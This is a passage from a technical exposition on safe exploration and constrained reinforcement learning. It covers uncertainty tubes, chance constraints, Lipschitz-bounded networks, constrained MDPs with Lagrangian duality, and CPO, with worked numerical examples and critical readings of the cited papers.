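where $K$ and $\Lambda$ are the gains. A ball of this radius around every point of the planned trajectory forms a *tube*. If the robot starts exactly on the plan, it stays inside the tube throughout.

Consider a pendulum that must keep its angle below 1.5 radians while it follows the plan $C\sin t$. With $K = 5$ and $\Lambda = 1$, $\gamma$ is 0.447. The numbers above then give:

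| Distance from the data | Bound on the error | Radius of the tube | Largest safe swing $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.81 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 2.81 | 1.26 | 0.24 |

A higher gain $K$ would shrink the tube, but only while the motor can supply the torque that the controller demands.

The exploration algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Predict the missing force, with its uncertainty, along every trajectory in a fixed list of candidates.
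2. Turn the uncertainty into a tube around each candidate.
3. Discard every candidate whose tube leaves the safe set.
4. Follow the most ambitious remaining candidate, add the new measurements to the data and refit the model.

The robot starts cautiously and becomes bolder as its tubes shrink. The algorithm resembles SafeOpt, except that it certifies whole trajectories instead of single settings.

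### Two tests in simulation

In the first test, a simulated pendulum with the 1.5-radian limit had to follow $\sin t$ in an unknown wind, which the simulator modelled as air drag. The candidates were $C\sin t$ with $C$ between 0 and 1. In the second test, a simulated drone descended from 1.5 metres and had to touch down at less than 1 metre per second. Its candidates differed in how fast they approached the ground and at what height they levelled off.

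In both tests, the algorithm chose gentle trajectories at first and gradually moved to more ambitious ones while staying safe. Liu and colleagues also ran the landing test with Gaussian processes in place of robust regression, using two standard kernels. Robust regression landed faster than any of the Gaussian-process versions. They attribute the slower landings to kernels that fit the ground effect badly, and report that the kernels were hard to tune, especially for forces with several components.

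The comparison supports only the modest conclusion that robust regression can need less tuning when nobody has a good kernel for the problem. The simulated ground effect was itself a four-layer neural network trained on real flight data, which may have favoured a method that fits neural networks. Landing time measures performance rather than safety, and the paper reports no failure rate over repeated explorations.

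### What the algorithm uses in place of the bound

In these tests, Liu and colleagues set $\epsilon_m$ to $\beta$ times the largest predicted standard deviation along the trajectory. They do not compute the proven bound, which would require the Lipschitz constant of a force that nobody has fully measured. They justify their choice by assuming that the true function follows the predicted normal distribution, in which case $\epsilon_m$ bounds the error with high probability if $\beta$ is large enough.

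However, they used a $\beta$ of only 0.5 for the pendulum and 1 for the drone. A normal variable falls within half a standard deviation of its mean 38% of the time, and within one standard deviation 68% of the time. Taking the largest standard deviation along the trajectory adds some margin, except at the most uncertain point.

The substitute also behaves differently far from the data. The proven bound grows without limit with distance, while the predicted standard deviation can never exceed that of the base distribution. In the worked example, the error bound at a distance of 1 is 2.81, but an algorithm with $\beta = 1$ would never allow for an error above 1. The algorithm also checks the uncertainty only on the planned path, although the robot may be anywhere in the tube, including where the model's uncertainty is higher.

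The proof of the bound also has a gap. The argument requires the largest error at any training state, but the proof uses an average variance instead. If nine training errors are 0.1 and the tenth is 2, the root-mean-square error is only 0.64. For noise-free measurements, one could repair the proof by using the largest training error, but the bound would still require a valid $L$, as LoSBO does.

### Planning with a stated risk

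Nakka, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems*, combine the same regression with a planner that designs new trajectories instead of choosing from a list. (The variance formula above is a one-dimensional version of theirs.) Their planner works under *chance constraints*, which limit the probability of crossing a boundary at any given moment. If the permitted risk is $p$ and the predicted position has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in the direction of a wall, the average position must stay at least

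$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

away from the wall. For a risk of 5%, this is 4.36 standard deviations. A normal distribution would need only 1.64, but the larger margin works for every distribution with the same mean and variance. With a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the planner would keep 0.87 metres from the wall instead of 0.33.

The planner can either save fuel or seek information by passing through states where the model is uncertain. Nakka and colleagues tested both on a simulated spacecraft robot that slides on a flat surface, with eight thrusters and unknown friction. It had to avoid a wall and a round obstacle, with the risk set at 5%. They counted collisions in 1,000 trials before and after 15 rounds of learning:

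| Planned trajectory | Collisions in the first round | Collisions after 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, with no risk limit | 699 | 563 |
| Information-seeking, with the risk limit | 227 | 107 |
| Fuel-saving, with the risk limit | 51 | 38 |

The constraints clearly helped, but the information-seeking plans still collided in 10.7% of trials at the end. Part of the excess over 5% could be because the limit applies to each moment, not the whole trajectory. Nakka and colleagues also attribute it to remaining errors in the learned model and to the model's corrections, which sometimes demanded more thrust than the thrusters could deliver. Their theorems allow the real robot to overstep a constraint by a bounded amount, given an assumed limit on the model's error.

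Training did not prevent every collision, so they added a separate runtime safeguard that adjusts the controls near obstacles. With the safeguard, there were no collisions in the 20 trials they show, but that is too few trials to establish a low failure rate.

### Bounding a network's sensitivity

Even when a dynamics model has well-calibrated error bars, the network that steers the robot can change its commands sharply in response to small changes in what it observes. Limiting the network's Lipschitz constant prevents this. If the constant is at most 2, an error of 0.1 metres in the observed position changes the commanded speed by at most 0.2 metres per second.

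The simplest way to bound the constant is to take the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch an input, and multiply these factors together. This bound can be very loose. Suppose the first layer multiplies one signal by 10 and another by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. The product of the largest factors is 100, but both signals leave the second layer at their original size.

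Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, obtain tighter bounds from a property of activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions that neurons apply to their inputs. The slope of the common ones always lies between 0 and 1. Compare what happens in the network for two different inputs. If the signal entering neuron $i$ differs by $\Delta v_i$ and its output differs by $\Delta\phi_i$, then

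$$\Delta\phi_i\,(\Delta v_i - \Delta\phi_i) \ge 0.$$

Now let $\Delta x$ be the difference between the two inputs and $\Delta f$ the difference between the network's two outputs. Suppose somebody finds non-negative weights $t_i$ such that, for every possible set of differences,

$$\|\Delta f\|^2 + 2\sum_i t_i\,\Delta\phi_i\,(\Delta v_i - \Delta\phi_i) \le L^2\,\|\Delta x\|^2.$$

The sum is never negative, so the output changes by at most $L$ times the change in the input. Finding the smallest such $L$ is a *semidefinite program*, an optimisation problem with a condition on the eigenvalues of a matrix. Solvers can reliably find the best solution, but the computation grows quickly with the number of neurons.

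### Training with a certificate

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, use this certificate during training. They keep two copies of the network's weights and alternate between them:

1. Adjust the first copy to fit the data, with a penalty for differing from the second.
2. Solve a semidefinite program that moves the second copy to weights with a low certified bound, while keeping it close to the first.
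3. Adjust a set of multipliers that push the two copies together, and repeat.

In another version of the method, the engineer chooses a bound in advance and the second step enforces it. The second copy then satisfies the bound in every iteration, even if training stops early. The first copy is not guaranteed to satisfy it until the two copies agree, and Pauli and colleagues do not prove that this ever happens. They also fix the weights $t_i$ beforehand, which makes the program solvable but the bound looser.

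They compared the method with ordinary training and with L2 regularisation, a standard penalty on large weights:

| Task | Training | Certified bound | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in the plane | Ordinary | 242 | 88.66% | 12.6 s |
| | L2 regularisation | 69.5 | 86.10% | 16.9 s |
| | Lipschitz | 67.2 | 90.56% | 531 s |
| Handwritten digits | Ordinary | 96.6 | 96.65% | 56.4 s |
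| | L2 regularisation | 9.49 | 90.58% | 57.4 s |
| | Lipschitz | 8.74 | 96.45% | 2,566 s |

On the digits, the method reduced the certified bound by a factor of 11 with almost no loss of accuracy, while L2 regularisation reached a similar bound but lost six percentage points of accuracy. However, training a network with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons took about 45 times as long as ordinary training. Both tasks are classification, and Pauli and colleagues did not train a planner or any other controller. They name control problems as a next step.

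Pauli and colleagues also found that the most accurate of the three certificate variants proposed by Fazlyab and colleagues is invalid. Their counterexample is a small network that closely imitates a cosine curve, whose slope reaches 1. The invalid variant would certify any positive bound on this network's slope, however small. Pauli and colleagues use a version without this error in their own method.

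### A planner with zero sensitivity

A limit on a network's sensitivity cannot establish safety by itself, because it restricts how much commands can differ between neighbouring states without ensuring that any of them is right. For example, a planner that always commands full speed can be represented by a network that ignores its input and returns a constant 10 metres per second. The network's Lipschitz constant is zero, so no sensor error or malicious change to the input can alter its output, but the planner will still drive into a wall in its path.

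A tight limit can also conflict with safety. Suppose the safe behaviour is to travel at 5 metres per second until 2 metres from a wall, and to command a stop by 1.5 metres. The commanded speed must fall by 5 metres per second over half a metre, which requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 10. A planner with a constant of 2 that commands 5 metres per second at 2 metres must command at least 4 metres per second at 1.5 metres. To be safe, it would have to start slowing down much earlier, and a training method that only trades accuracy against sensitivity does not ensure this.

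The limit is useful when combined with a check of the commands themselves. Suppose a corridor has a speed limit of 3 metres per second, the command depends only on the position along it, and an engineer tests the planner every 10 centimetres, so that no position is more than 5 centimetres from a tested one. With a Lipschitz constant of 2, the command at any position differs from the nearest tested command by at most 0.1 metres per second. If every tested command is 2.9 or less, the planner never commands more than 3 anywhere in the corridor. With a constant of 200, commands between the tested positions could exceed the nearest tested command by up to 10 metres per second.

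### How large the networks have become

Network size matters because planners that use camera images are far larger than the networks in Pauli and colleagues' experiments. In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues bounded the sensitivity of a network with 50,000 hidden neurons in about 12 minutes. They split the network into blocks of five layers and multiplied the blocks' bounds, which loses some accuracy. But they calculated this bound once, after training, whereas Pauli and colleagues must solve an optimisation problem repeatedly during training.

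ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, reduce the cost by giving each layer its own constraint and checking it through random projections. The combined bound is then the product of the layers' largest stretching factors, the same loose kind of bound that the semidefinite program was meant to improve on, and it holds only with high probability. With this method they trained ResNet18, a well-known image network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs in about 26 minutes. It reached an accuracy of 63% with a bound of about 65,000, which would allow a change of 0.001 in the input to change the output by 65. A planner with such a bound would have almost no useful guarantee, even if its true sensitivity were much lower.

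Other researchers design the layers so that the network has a small Lipschitz constant from the start. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review ten years of this work and explain how to certify such a network's output for a given input with only the computation needed to run it once. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends the approach to image classifiers with more than a billion parameters. This answers, at least for image classification, the old objection that certificates work only for tiny networks. On ImageNet, *LipNeXt* improves on earlier certified networks by 8% for input changes of size up to 1, and by 3% for changes up to 36/255.

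Enforcing a low Lipschitz bound can make transformers, the networks behind language models, much less accurate. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports a model with 145 million parameters that kept its Lipschitz constant below 10 but reached only 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% required raising the certified bound to $10^{264}$, which is too large to rule out anything in practice. The true constant may be far smaller, but nobody can rely on that without a better certificate.

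One alternative is to bound the network's sensitivity only near particular inputs. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) notes that local Lipschitz constants can be computed accurately for very small regions, but that the usual methods give uninformative bounds over large ones. For a planner, local bounds could help with small sensor errors around a known state, but covering every road and obstacle would take a great many regions.

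Recent work also applies sensitivity bounds to networks that control physical systems. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) combines these bounds with a linear model of the system and a description of its unmodelled dynamics. The resulting check does not grow in size with the network's depth, and it can certify that trajectories from different starting points converge, which is a form of stability. Convergence does not guarantee that the trajectories avoid obstacles, since they could all converge on a path that hits one.

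## Constraints on expected cost

A constraint limits the amount of harm, and the planner earns as much reward as it can within that limit. A penalty instead subtracts reward for harm, so the amount of harm depends on the size of the penalty. An operator who can tolerate one collision in 2,000 trips can set that rate as the constraint, without working out which penalty would produce it. However, the usual constraint limits only the average over many runs, so a policy can satisfy it even if some runs go very badly.

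### A budget for collisions

A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, attaches a cost $c(s,a)$ to each step as well as a reward. The cost is never negative, and it could be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The standard reference is Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, a book about controllers that must optimise one objective while keeping others within limits. With a single cost, the problem is

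$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

The number $d$ is the *cost budget*.

For the vehicle with a fast and a slow road, a limit of one collision in 2,000 trips is 0.0005 expected collisions a trip. As in the earlier discussion of penalties, the best policy within this limit takes the fast road with probability $q = 0.5$ and earns an expected reward of 9 a trip. This policy meets the constraint exactly, but a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a year would still have 50 collisions a year on average.

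The random choice is essential here. A policy that always takes the same road has to take the slow one, which earns only 8. In an ordinary Markov decision process, by contrast, some policy without randomness is always among the best. To see why constraints change this, consider how often a policy uses each state and action, with later steps discounted:

$$\nu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

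This is the policy's *occupancy measure*. The expected return is the sum of $\nu_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all states and actions, divided by $1-\gamma$, and the expected cost has the same form. Both are linear in $\nu_\pi$, so the CMDP becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. With finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner. A cost constraint cuts through the solid and creates new corners, which are mixtures of the old ones. In the example, the solid is the line from $q = 0$ to $q = 1$, and the budget cuts it at 0.5.

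Szepesvári (2020) explains in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that an optimal policy needs no memory beyond the current state and, with $n$ constraints, has to randomise in at most $n$ states. This depends on using the same discount factor for reward and cost. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) point out in *PROSH* that a memoryless optimal policy may not exist if the two factors differ.

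Randomisation is awkward in practice because a driving decision made at random is hard to justify. But requiring a policy without randomness can greatly reduce the reward. Even checking whether any such policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every large problem.

Szepesvári also shows that the best policy can depend on where runs start. Suppose half of all trips start from a second depot that has only a safe road. Every vehicle from the first depot can then take the fast road, and the average over all trips will still be within the budget of 0.0005 collisions per trip. But people who live along the fast road face twice as many collisions per trip as the budget seems to allow.

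### The multiplier is a price

A *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda \ge 0$ turns the constraint into a penalty. In the example, where the expected return is $8 + 2q$ and the collision probability is $q/1000$, the combined objective, called the Lagrangian, is

$$L(q,\lambda) = 8 + 2q - \lambda\left(\frac{q}{1000} - 0.0005\right).$$

The planner pays $\lambda$ for each collision and gets a fixed refund for its budget. For a given $\lambda$, the refund does not affect which policy is best, so this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty. Let $D(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $L$ that any policy achieves:

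| Multiplier $\lambda$ | Best policy | $D(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always the fast road | 10 |
| 1,000 | Always the fast road | 9.5 |
| 2,000 | Any mixture of the roads | 9 |
| 3,000 | Always the slow road | 9.5 |
| 4,000 | Always the slow road | 10 |

$D(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on the constrained optimum, because the Lagrangian does not penalise a policy that stays within its budget. The *dual problem* is to find the multiplier that minimises this bound. Here the minimum is 9, and the multiplier that achieves it, $\lambda = 2{,}000$, equals the penalty threshold in the earlier example.

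The multiplier measures how much the reward rises per unit of budget when the budget increases slightly. If the operator raises the budget by 0.0001, the vehicle can take the fast road 60% of the time and earn 9.2, a gain of $2{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 0.2$.

The tie at $\lambda = 2{,}000$ is the reason why, as noted earlier, no fixed penalty per collision can pick out the half-and-half policy.

### What a zero duality gap establishes

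The difference between the lowest value of $D(\lambda)$ and the constrained optimum is the *duality gap*. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that this gap is zero under three assumptions:

- the reward and cost at each step are bounded;
- some policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget (this is Slater's condition);
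- the planner may use any policy, including any random one.

The proof uses the fact that a mixture of two occupancy measures is also the occupancy measure of some policy. Given the best policy for a small budget and the best for a large one, some third policy therefore has a return and a cost halfway between theirs. This means each extra unit of budget adds no more return than the one before it, and the duality gap is then zero by a standard theorem of convex analysis.

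In the two-road example, both values are 9, which agrees with the theorem. Equal values do not imply that every policy that is optimal at the right multiplier meets the constraint. The third assumption also matters, because if the vehicle could use only policies without randomness, the best permitted return would fall to 8 while the dual value stayed at 9.

A neural network cannot represent every random policy. If it can imitate any policy to within an error $\varepsilon$ in every state, Paternain and colleagues show that its dual value falls below the true optimum by at most

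$$\big(B_r + \lambda B_c\big)\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_r$ and $B_c$ bound the reward and cost per step and $\lambda$ is the multiplier for a slightly tighter constraint. If both bounds are 1, the multiplier is 10, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the shortfall could be 11 out of a maximum return of 100. They also acknowledge that most networks in use output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. If the best policy passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, the mean action is to drive straight into it.

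Two years later, the same four researchers examined the missing step from value to policy in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise stay in a third place as much as possible. At the optimal multipliers, all three places are worth the same, so every policy has the same value, including those that never visit one of the regions.

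Their remedy is to train a policy that takes the multiplier as an input, and to keep adjusting the multiplier while the system is in use. For the vehicle, the update after each trip is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{collisions} - 0.0005)\big).$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 4,000, the vehicle takes the fast road until it crashes, switches to the slow road for about 1,000 to 2,000 trips, and then returns to the fast road. With a step size of 100, it would make roughly 40,000 trips and have about 40 collisions before first switching to the slow road.

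Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the long-run average meets the constraint, and that the average return is close to optimal if $\eta$ is small. In their simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it succeeded in all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps. The method suits monitoring, where the agent can make up for lost time, but is less suited to preventing collisions, because later safe behaviour does not undo a crash.

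The theorem also assumes fixed transition probabilities. If a constraint must hold for the worst case in a range of possible probabilities, the gap can be greater than zero. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small counterexample. The gap in this example disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. So an operator who is unsure of the fast road's collision rate cannot assume that the dual problem gives the right answer.

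### Can a single reward express safety?

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. *Reward is Enough*, which he wrote with three colleagues, goes further. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley summarise it as arguing that maximising reward is enough to explain all aspects of natural and artificial intelligence.

Szepesvári uses constrained problems to argue that one reward is not enough for every problem. He calls it a fallacy that the right multiplier merges reward and cost into one reward, and concludes that a CMDP cannot in general be rewritten as an ordinary decision process with the same states and actions. Despite its title, *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a reward that stays fixed over time cannot express a wider class of goals that includes CMDPs.

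Bowling and colleagues reply in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) that some constrained objectives are not goals by their definition. They count a preference as a goal only if it satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of rational choice and a fifth axiom about rewards over time. The axiom of *independence* requires anyone who prefers the slow road to the fast one to also prefer a gamble that includes the slow road to the same gamble with the fast road in its place.

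The operator with a budget of 0.0005 violates this axiom. Always taking the fast road breaks the limit, so the operator prefers always taking the slow one. Suppose a coin toss decides each trip, and tails means the slow road. By independence, the operator should prefer the slow road on heads too, but the operator prefers the fast road, because that policy earns 9 instead of 8 and stays within budget. The objective also violates the axiom of *continuity*, since the best policy becomes unacceptable as soon as $q$ rises above 0.5.

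This reply is reasonable if the budget is supposed to express how bad a collision is. Once the coin has landed on heads, the vehicle takes the risk that the operator would not accept on every trip. Somebody with a settled view of how bad collisions are would assign them a fixed penalty instead of tossing a coin. But a limit can also come from outside, for example from a regulator who permits one collision per 2,000 trips. The operator then has to meet the limit whether or not it satisfies the axioms.

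*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) questions whether the axioms suit every goal. A designer who uses a single reward has to assume that all outcomes can be compared on one scale. For the vehicle, this means enough extra deliveries would make up for an injury, which many people would reject.

This dispute matters little for safety if the operator tolerates no collisions, because any penalty above 2,000 then makes the slow road the only optimal choice. The difficulty arises when the operator tolerates a limited amount of harm. Even then, a single reward could work if the state included the result of a coin toss, because the designer could reward the vehicle for taking the fast road on heads and the slow road on tails. But the designer would first have to solve the constrained problem to find the right odds.

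### Stricter limits

Researchers have proposed several constraints that, unlike a limit on the mean, take account of how harm is spread across runs:

- A *chance constraint* limits the probability that a run contains any violation.
- A *tail-risk constraint* limits the mean cost of the worst runs, such as the worst 5%. This mean is the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR.
- An *almost-sure constraint* caps the total cost of a run with probability one.
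- A *state-wise constraint* requires every state that the system visits to be safe.

Suppose the cost of a run is the number of time steps a car spends too close to a cyclist. The table compares what happens under three policies in a typical 100 runs.

| Constraint | 1 unsafe step in every run | 8 unsafe steps in 4 runs, none in 96 | 40 unsafe steps in 2 runs, none in 98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of at most 1 | Passes (1) | Passes (0.32) | Passes (0.8) |
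| Any violation in at most 5% of runs | Fails (100%) | Passes (4%) | Passes (2%) |
| Mean of the worst 5% of at most 10 | Passes (1) | Passes (6.4) | Fails (16) |
| Never more than 5 in a run | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| No unsafe state at all | Fails | Fails | Fails |

All three policies satisfy the limit on the mean. The last policy also satisfies the chance constraint, although its two bad runs are by far the worst in the table. Once a run contains one unsafe step, further unsafe steps do not raise the probability of a violation, so a chance constraint does not penalise them.

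These differences depend on how much the severity of harm varies. On the two roads, a trip has either one collision or none. If the collision probability is $p$, the mean cost is also $p$, and the mean cost of the worst 5% of trips is $p/0.05$ when $p$ is at most 5%. The mean, chance and tail-risk constraints then differ only in their thresholds.

An ordinary CMDP can express the state-wise constraint if its budget is zero. Costs are never negative, so their mean can be zero only if practically every run is free of violations. The discount factor for the cost also has to be positive. Szepesvári suggests in a footnote setting both it and the budget to zero, but then only the first step of each run would count.

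Practitioners rarely set the budget to zero. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that the usual positive budget permits some harm on average, so it is unsuitable for hard requirements such as avoiding collisions. With a zero budget, however, no policy can have a cost strictly below the budget, so Slater's condition fails and the zero-gap theorem does not apply. A zero budget may also be impossible to meet in a random environment, where even the safest policy may have some chance of a violation from most states.

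Ganai and colleagues therefore estimate the probability $\phi(s)$ that a run starting in state $s$ ever contains a violation. It is 1 if $s$ is itself unsafe, and otherwise it is the average of $\phi$ over the possible next states. If a car has a 2% chance of skidding into a state where $\phi = 0.5$ and is otherwise certain to stay safe, $\phi$ for its current state is 0.01. In states where some policy avoids violations, their method maximises reward among such policies. In other states, it aims to return to safety with as little accumulated cost as possible. They prove that training converges to a locally optimal policy for this objective, which is weaker than proving that the policy never causes a violation.

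### What the stricter limits cost

A limit on the tail, like the cap on total damage described earlier, usually requires the planner to track the cost so far. The standard solution is to add this running total to the state. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) traces this solution to work on chance constraints in 2011 and on CVaR in 2018.

The constraints also differ in how much data it takes to check them. In the table, the policy with two very bad runs per 100 has a 13% chance of completing 100 test runs without a violation, and its estimated mean cost would then be zero. An estimate of the worst 5% relies directly on only one run in 20, so collecting 100 such runs takes about 2,000 runs. Confirming with 95% confidence that at most 5% of runs contain a violation takes 59 runs, all without violations. Establishing that an almost-sure or state-wise constraint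 holds requires an argument from a model of the system, because test runs without violations are not enough.

The loss in return depends on the task. On the two roads, ruling out collisions reduces the return from 9 to 8. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give a similar example in which the best policy within an expected-cost budget chooses between two actions with equal probability. A conventional shield would exclude this policy because it would block the action that can break the limit. They call the mixed policy "safe" only in the sense that its *average* cost stays within the budget.

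In larger problems, the price can be small. Moghimi and Ávila Pires limit the expected amount by which a run's cost exceeds a threshold $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\text{cost} - b,\ 0)\big].$$

With $b = 5$, this is 0, 0.12 and 0.7 for the three policies in the table, so the policy with the longest violations ranks worst. Clean runs cannot offset the excess in bad ones.

They compared this constraint with an ordinary limit on the mean in a simulated task where a car has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. Under the ordinary limit, the average cost was slightly below the budget, but individual runs often exceeded it, sometimes by more than a factor of two. The stricter constraint reduced the expected excess to almost zero, with a relatively small loss of return. They also report that earlier attempts to enforce stricter constraints had often improved results on benchmarks that measure only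 average cost. This suggests that the older methods were not finding the best policies within their budgets, since a stricter constraint cannot raise the true optimum.

Ordinary CMDPs remain the standard framework, and Moghimi and Ávila Pires present their method as the first practical one for this more general kind of constraint. Their planner takes the budget as an input, so an operator can tighten it after training and measure how much return is lost. The method relies on a neural network's estimate of the distribution of costs, and such estimates have the least data for rare, severe outcomes.

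## Algorithms for constrained policy optimisation

The linear program for a constrained decision problem requires finitely many states and known transition probabilities, and problems for neural planners usually meet neither condition. A neural planner has thousands of parameters or more, and in practice designers estimate its expected cost by running it many times and averaging the results. Training algorithms therefore change the policy in small updates and estimate reward and cost as they go.

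Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) calculates at every update how far the policy can move without exceeding the cost budget. Lagrangian methods instead subtract a weighted cost penalty from the reward and adjust the weight gradually. They are simpler than CPO and have often matched or beaten it on benchmarks, but their costs tend to swing above and below the budget during training.

### One update of CPO

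*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented CPO as the first general-purpose method that could train neural networks while nearly satisfying the constraint at every update. Each update has seven steps.

1. *Run the current policy and estimate advantages.* The reward advantage of an action is the extra reward it leads to, compared with what the policy earns on average from the same state. The cost advantage is the same comparison for cost. Suppose the vehicle in the two-road example takes the fast road half the time. It earns 9 a trip on average, with 0.0005 collisions, so the fast road has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 0.0005.
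2. *Predict the cost of a new policy.* CPO adds the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions to the old policy's cost:
$$J_C(\pi') \approx J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$
Here $J_C$ is the expected discounted cost, $A_C^{\pi}$ is the cost advantage and $d^{\pi}$ describes how often the *old* policy visits each state. The formula would be exact with the new policy's visits, but nobody has data on those yet.
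3. *Limit the change.* The prediction is reliable only if the two policies are similar. CPO therefore requires their average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, to be at most a small number $\delta$. The policies that meet this requirement form the *trust region*. With $\delta = 0.01$, a policy that takes the fast road 50% of the time could raise this to about 57% in one update, if the cost budget allowed it.
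4. *Simplify the problem.* For small steps, CPO treats reward and cost as linear in the network's parameters and the KL divergence as quadratic. If $x$ is the change in the parameters, the problem becomes
$$\max_x\ g^{\top}x \quad\text{subject to}\quad c + b^{\top}x \le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,x^{\top}Hx \le \delta.$$
The vectors $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost, $c$ is the current cost minus the budget, and $H$ describes how fast the KL divergence grows in each direction.
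5. *Solve the dual problem.* The solution has the form $x = \frac{1}{\lambda}H^{-1}(g - \nu b)$, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier for the trust region and $\nu$ the multiplier for cost. CPO only has to find these two numbers, and with a single cost constraint there is a formula for them. Inverting $H$ would take too long for a large network, so CPO approximates the products it needs with an iterative method.
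6. *Recover if necessary.* If no step inside the trust region brings the predicted cost within the budget, CPO ignores the reward and reduces cost as fast as it can.
7. *Search along the line.* CPO shortens the proposed step until the original estimates, without the simplifications of step 4, satisfy the constraints.

A network with two parameters illustrates this. Let the reward gradient be $g = (3,4)$ and the cost gradient be $b = (0,10)$, so that only the second parameter affects cost, and let the trust region be a circle of radius 0.1. Without a cost limit, the best step is $(0.06, 0.08)$, which raises the reward by 0.5 and the cost by 0.8. The table shows what CPO does instead.

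| Current cost | Step | Predicted change in reward | Predicted cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 below the budget | (0.087, 0.05) | +0.46 | At the budget |
| 0.5 above the budget | (0.087, −0.05) | +0.06 | At the budget |
| 2 above the budget | (0, −0.1) | −0.40 | 1 above the budget |

In the first row, the cost multiplier $\nu$ is 0.23. This is the weight on cost relative to reward at this update, and CPO recalculates it from scratch at the next one.

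### What the worst-case bound allows

Achiam and colleagues first derive an update with a stronger guarantee than CPO. It adds a margin to the predicted cost that grows with the square root of the KL divergence. If the starting policy is within the budget, every later policy is too. However, the margin is so steep for discount factors near 1 that the policy might hardly move. CPO drops the margin and relies on the trust region, which leaves a weaker guarantee:

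$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage relative to the old policy. Suppose a fall costs 1 and, in one state beside a drop, the robot is 10 percentage points more likely to fall under the new policy than under the old one. Then $\epsilon$ is at least about 0.1, even if the robot rarely visits that state.

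The bound follows from how much a change of policy can alter the states visited. Achiam and colleagues prove that the total difference in visiting frequencies is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average distance between the policies' action probabilities. Each unit of this difference can distort the predicted cost by up to $\epsilon$, and summing discounted costs gives a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. A standard inequality then limits the distance between the policies to $\sqrt{\delta/2}$.

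These values show how much excess the formula permits when the cost per step is between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1:

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Trust region $\delta$ | Permitted excess over the budget | Largest possible discounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 140 | 100 |
| 0.995 | 0.01 | 563 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 0.0000005 | 1 | 100 |

In the second row, the permitted excess is larger than any cost the planner could incur, so the bound excludes nothing. The third row uses the discount factor and trust region from the paper's experiments. Reducing the excess to 1 with $\gamma = 0.99$ would require a trust region about 20,000 times smaller, which would make training extremely slow. The theorem cannot rule out an overshoot of 140, but it does not imply that CPO will overshoot by that much.

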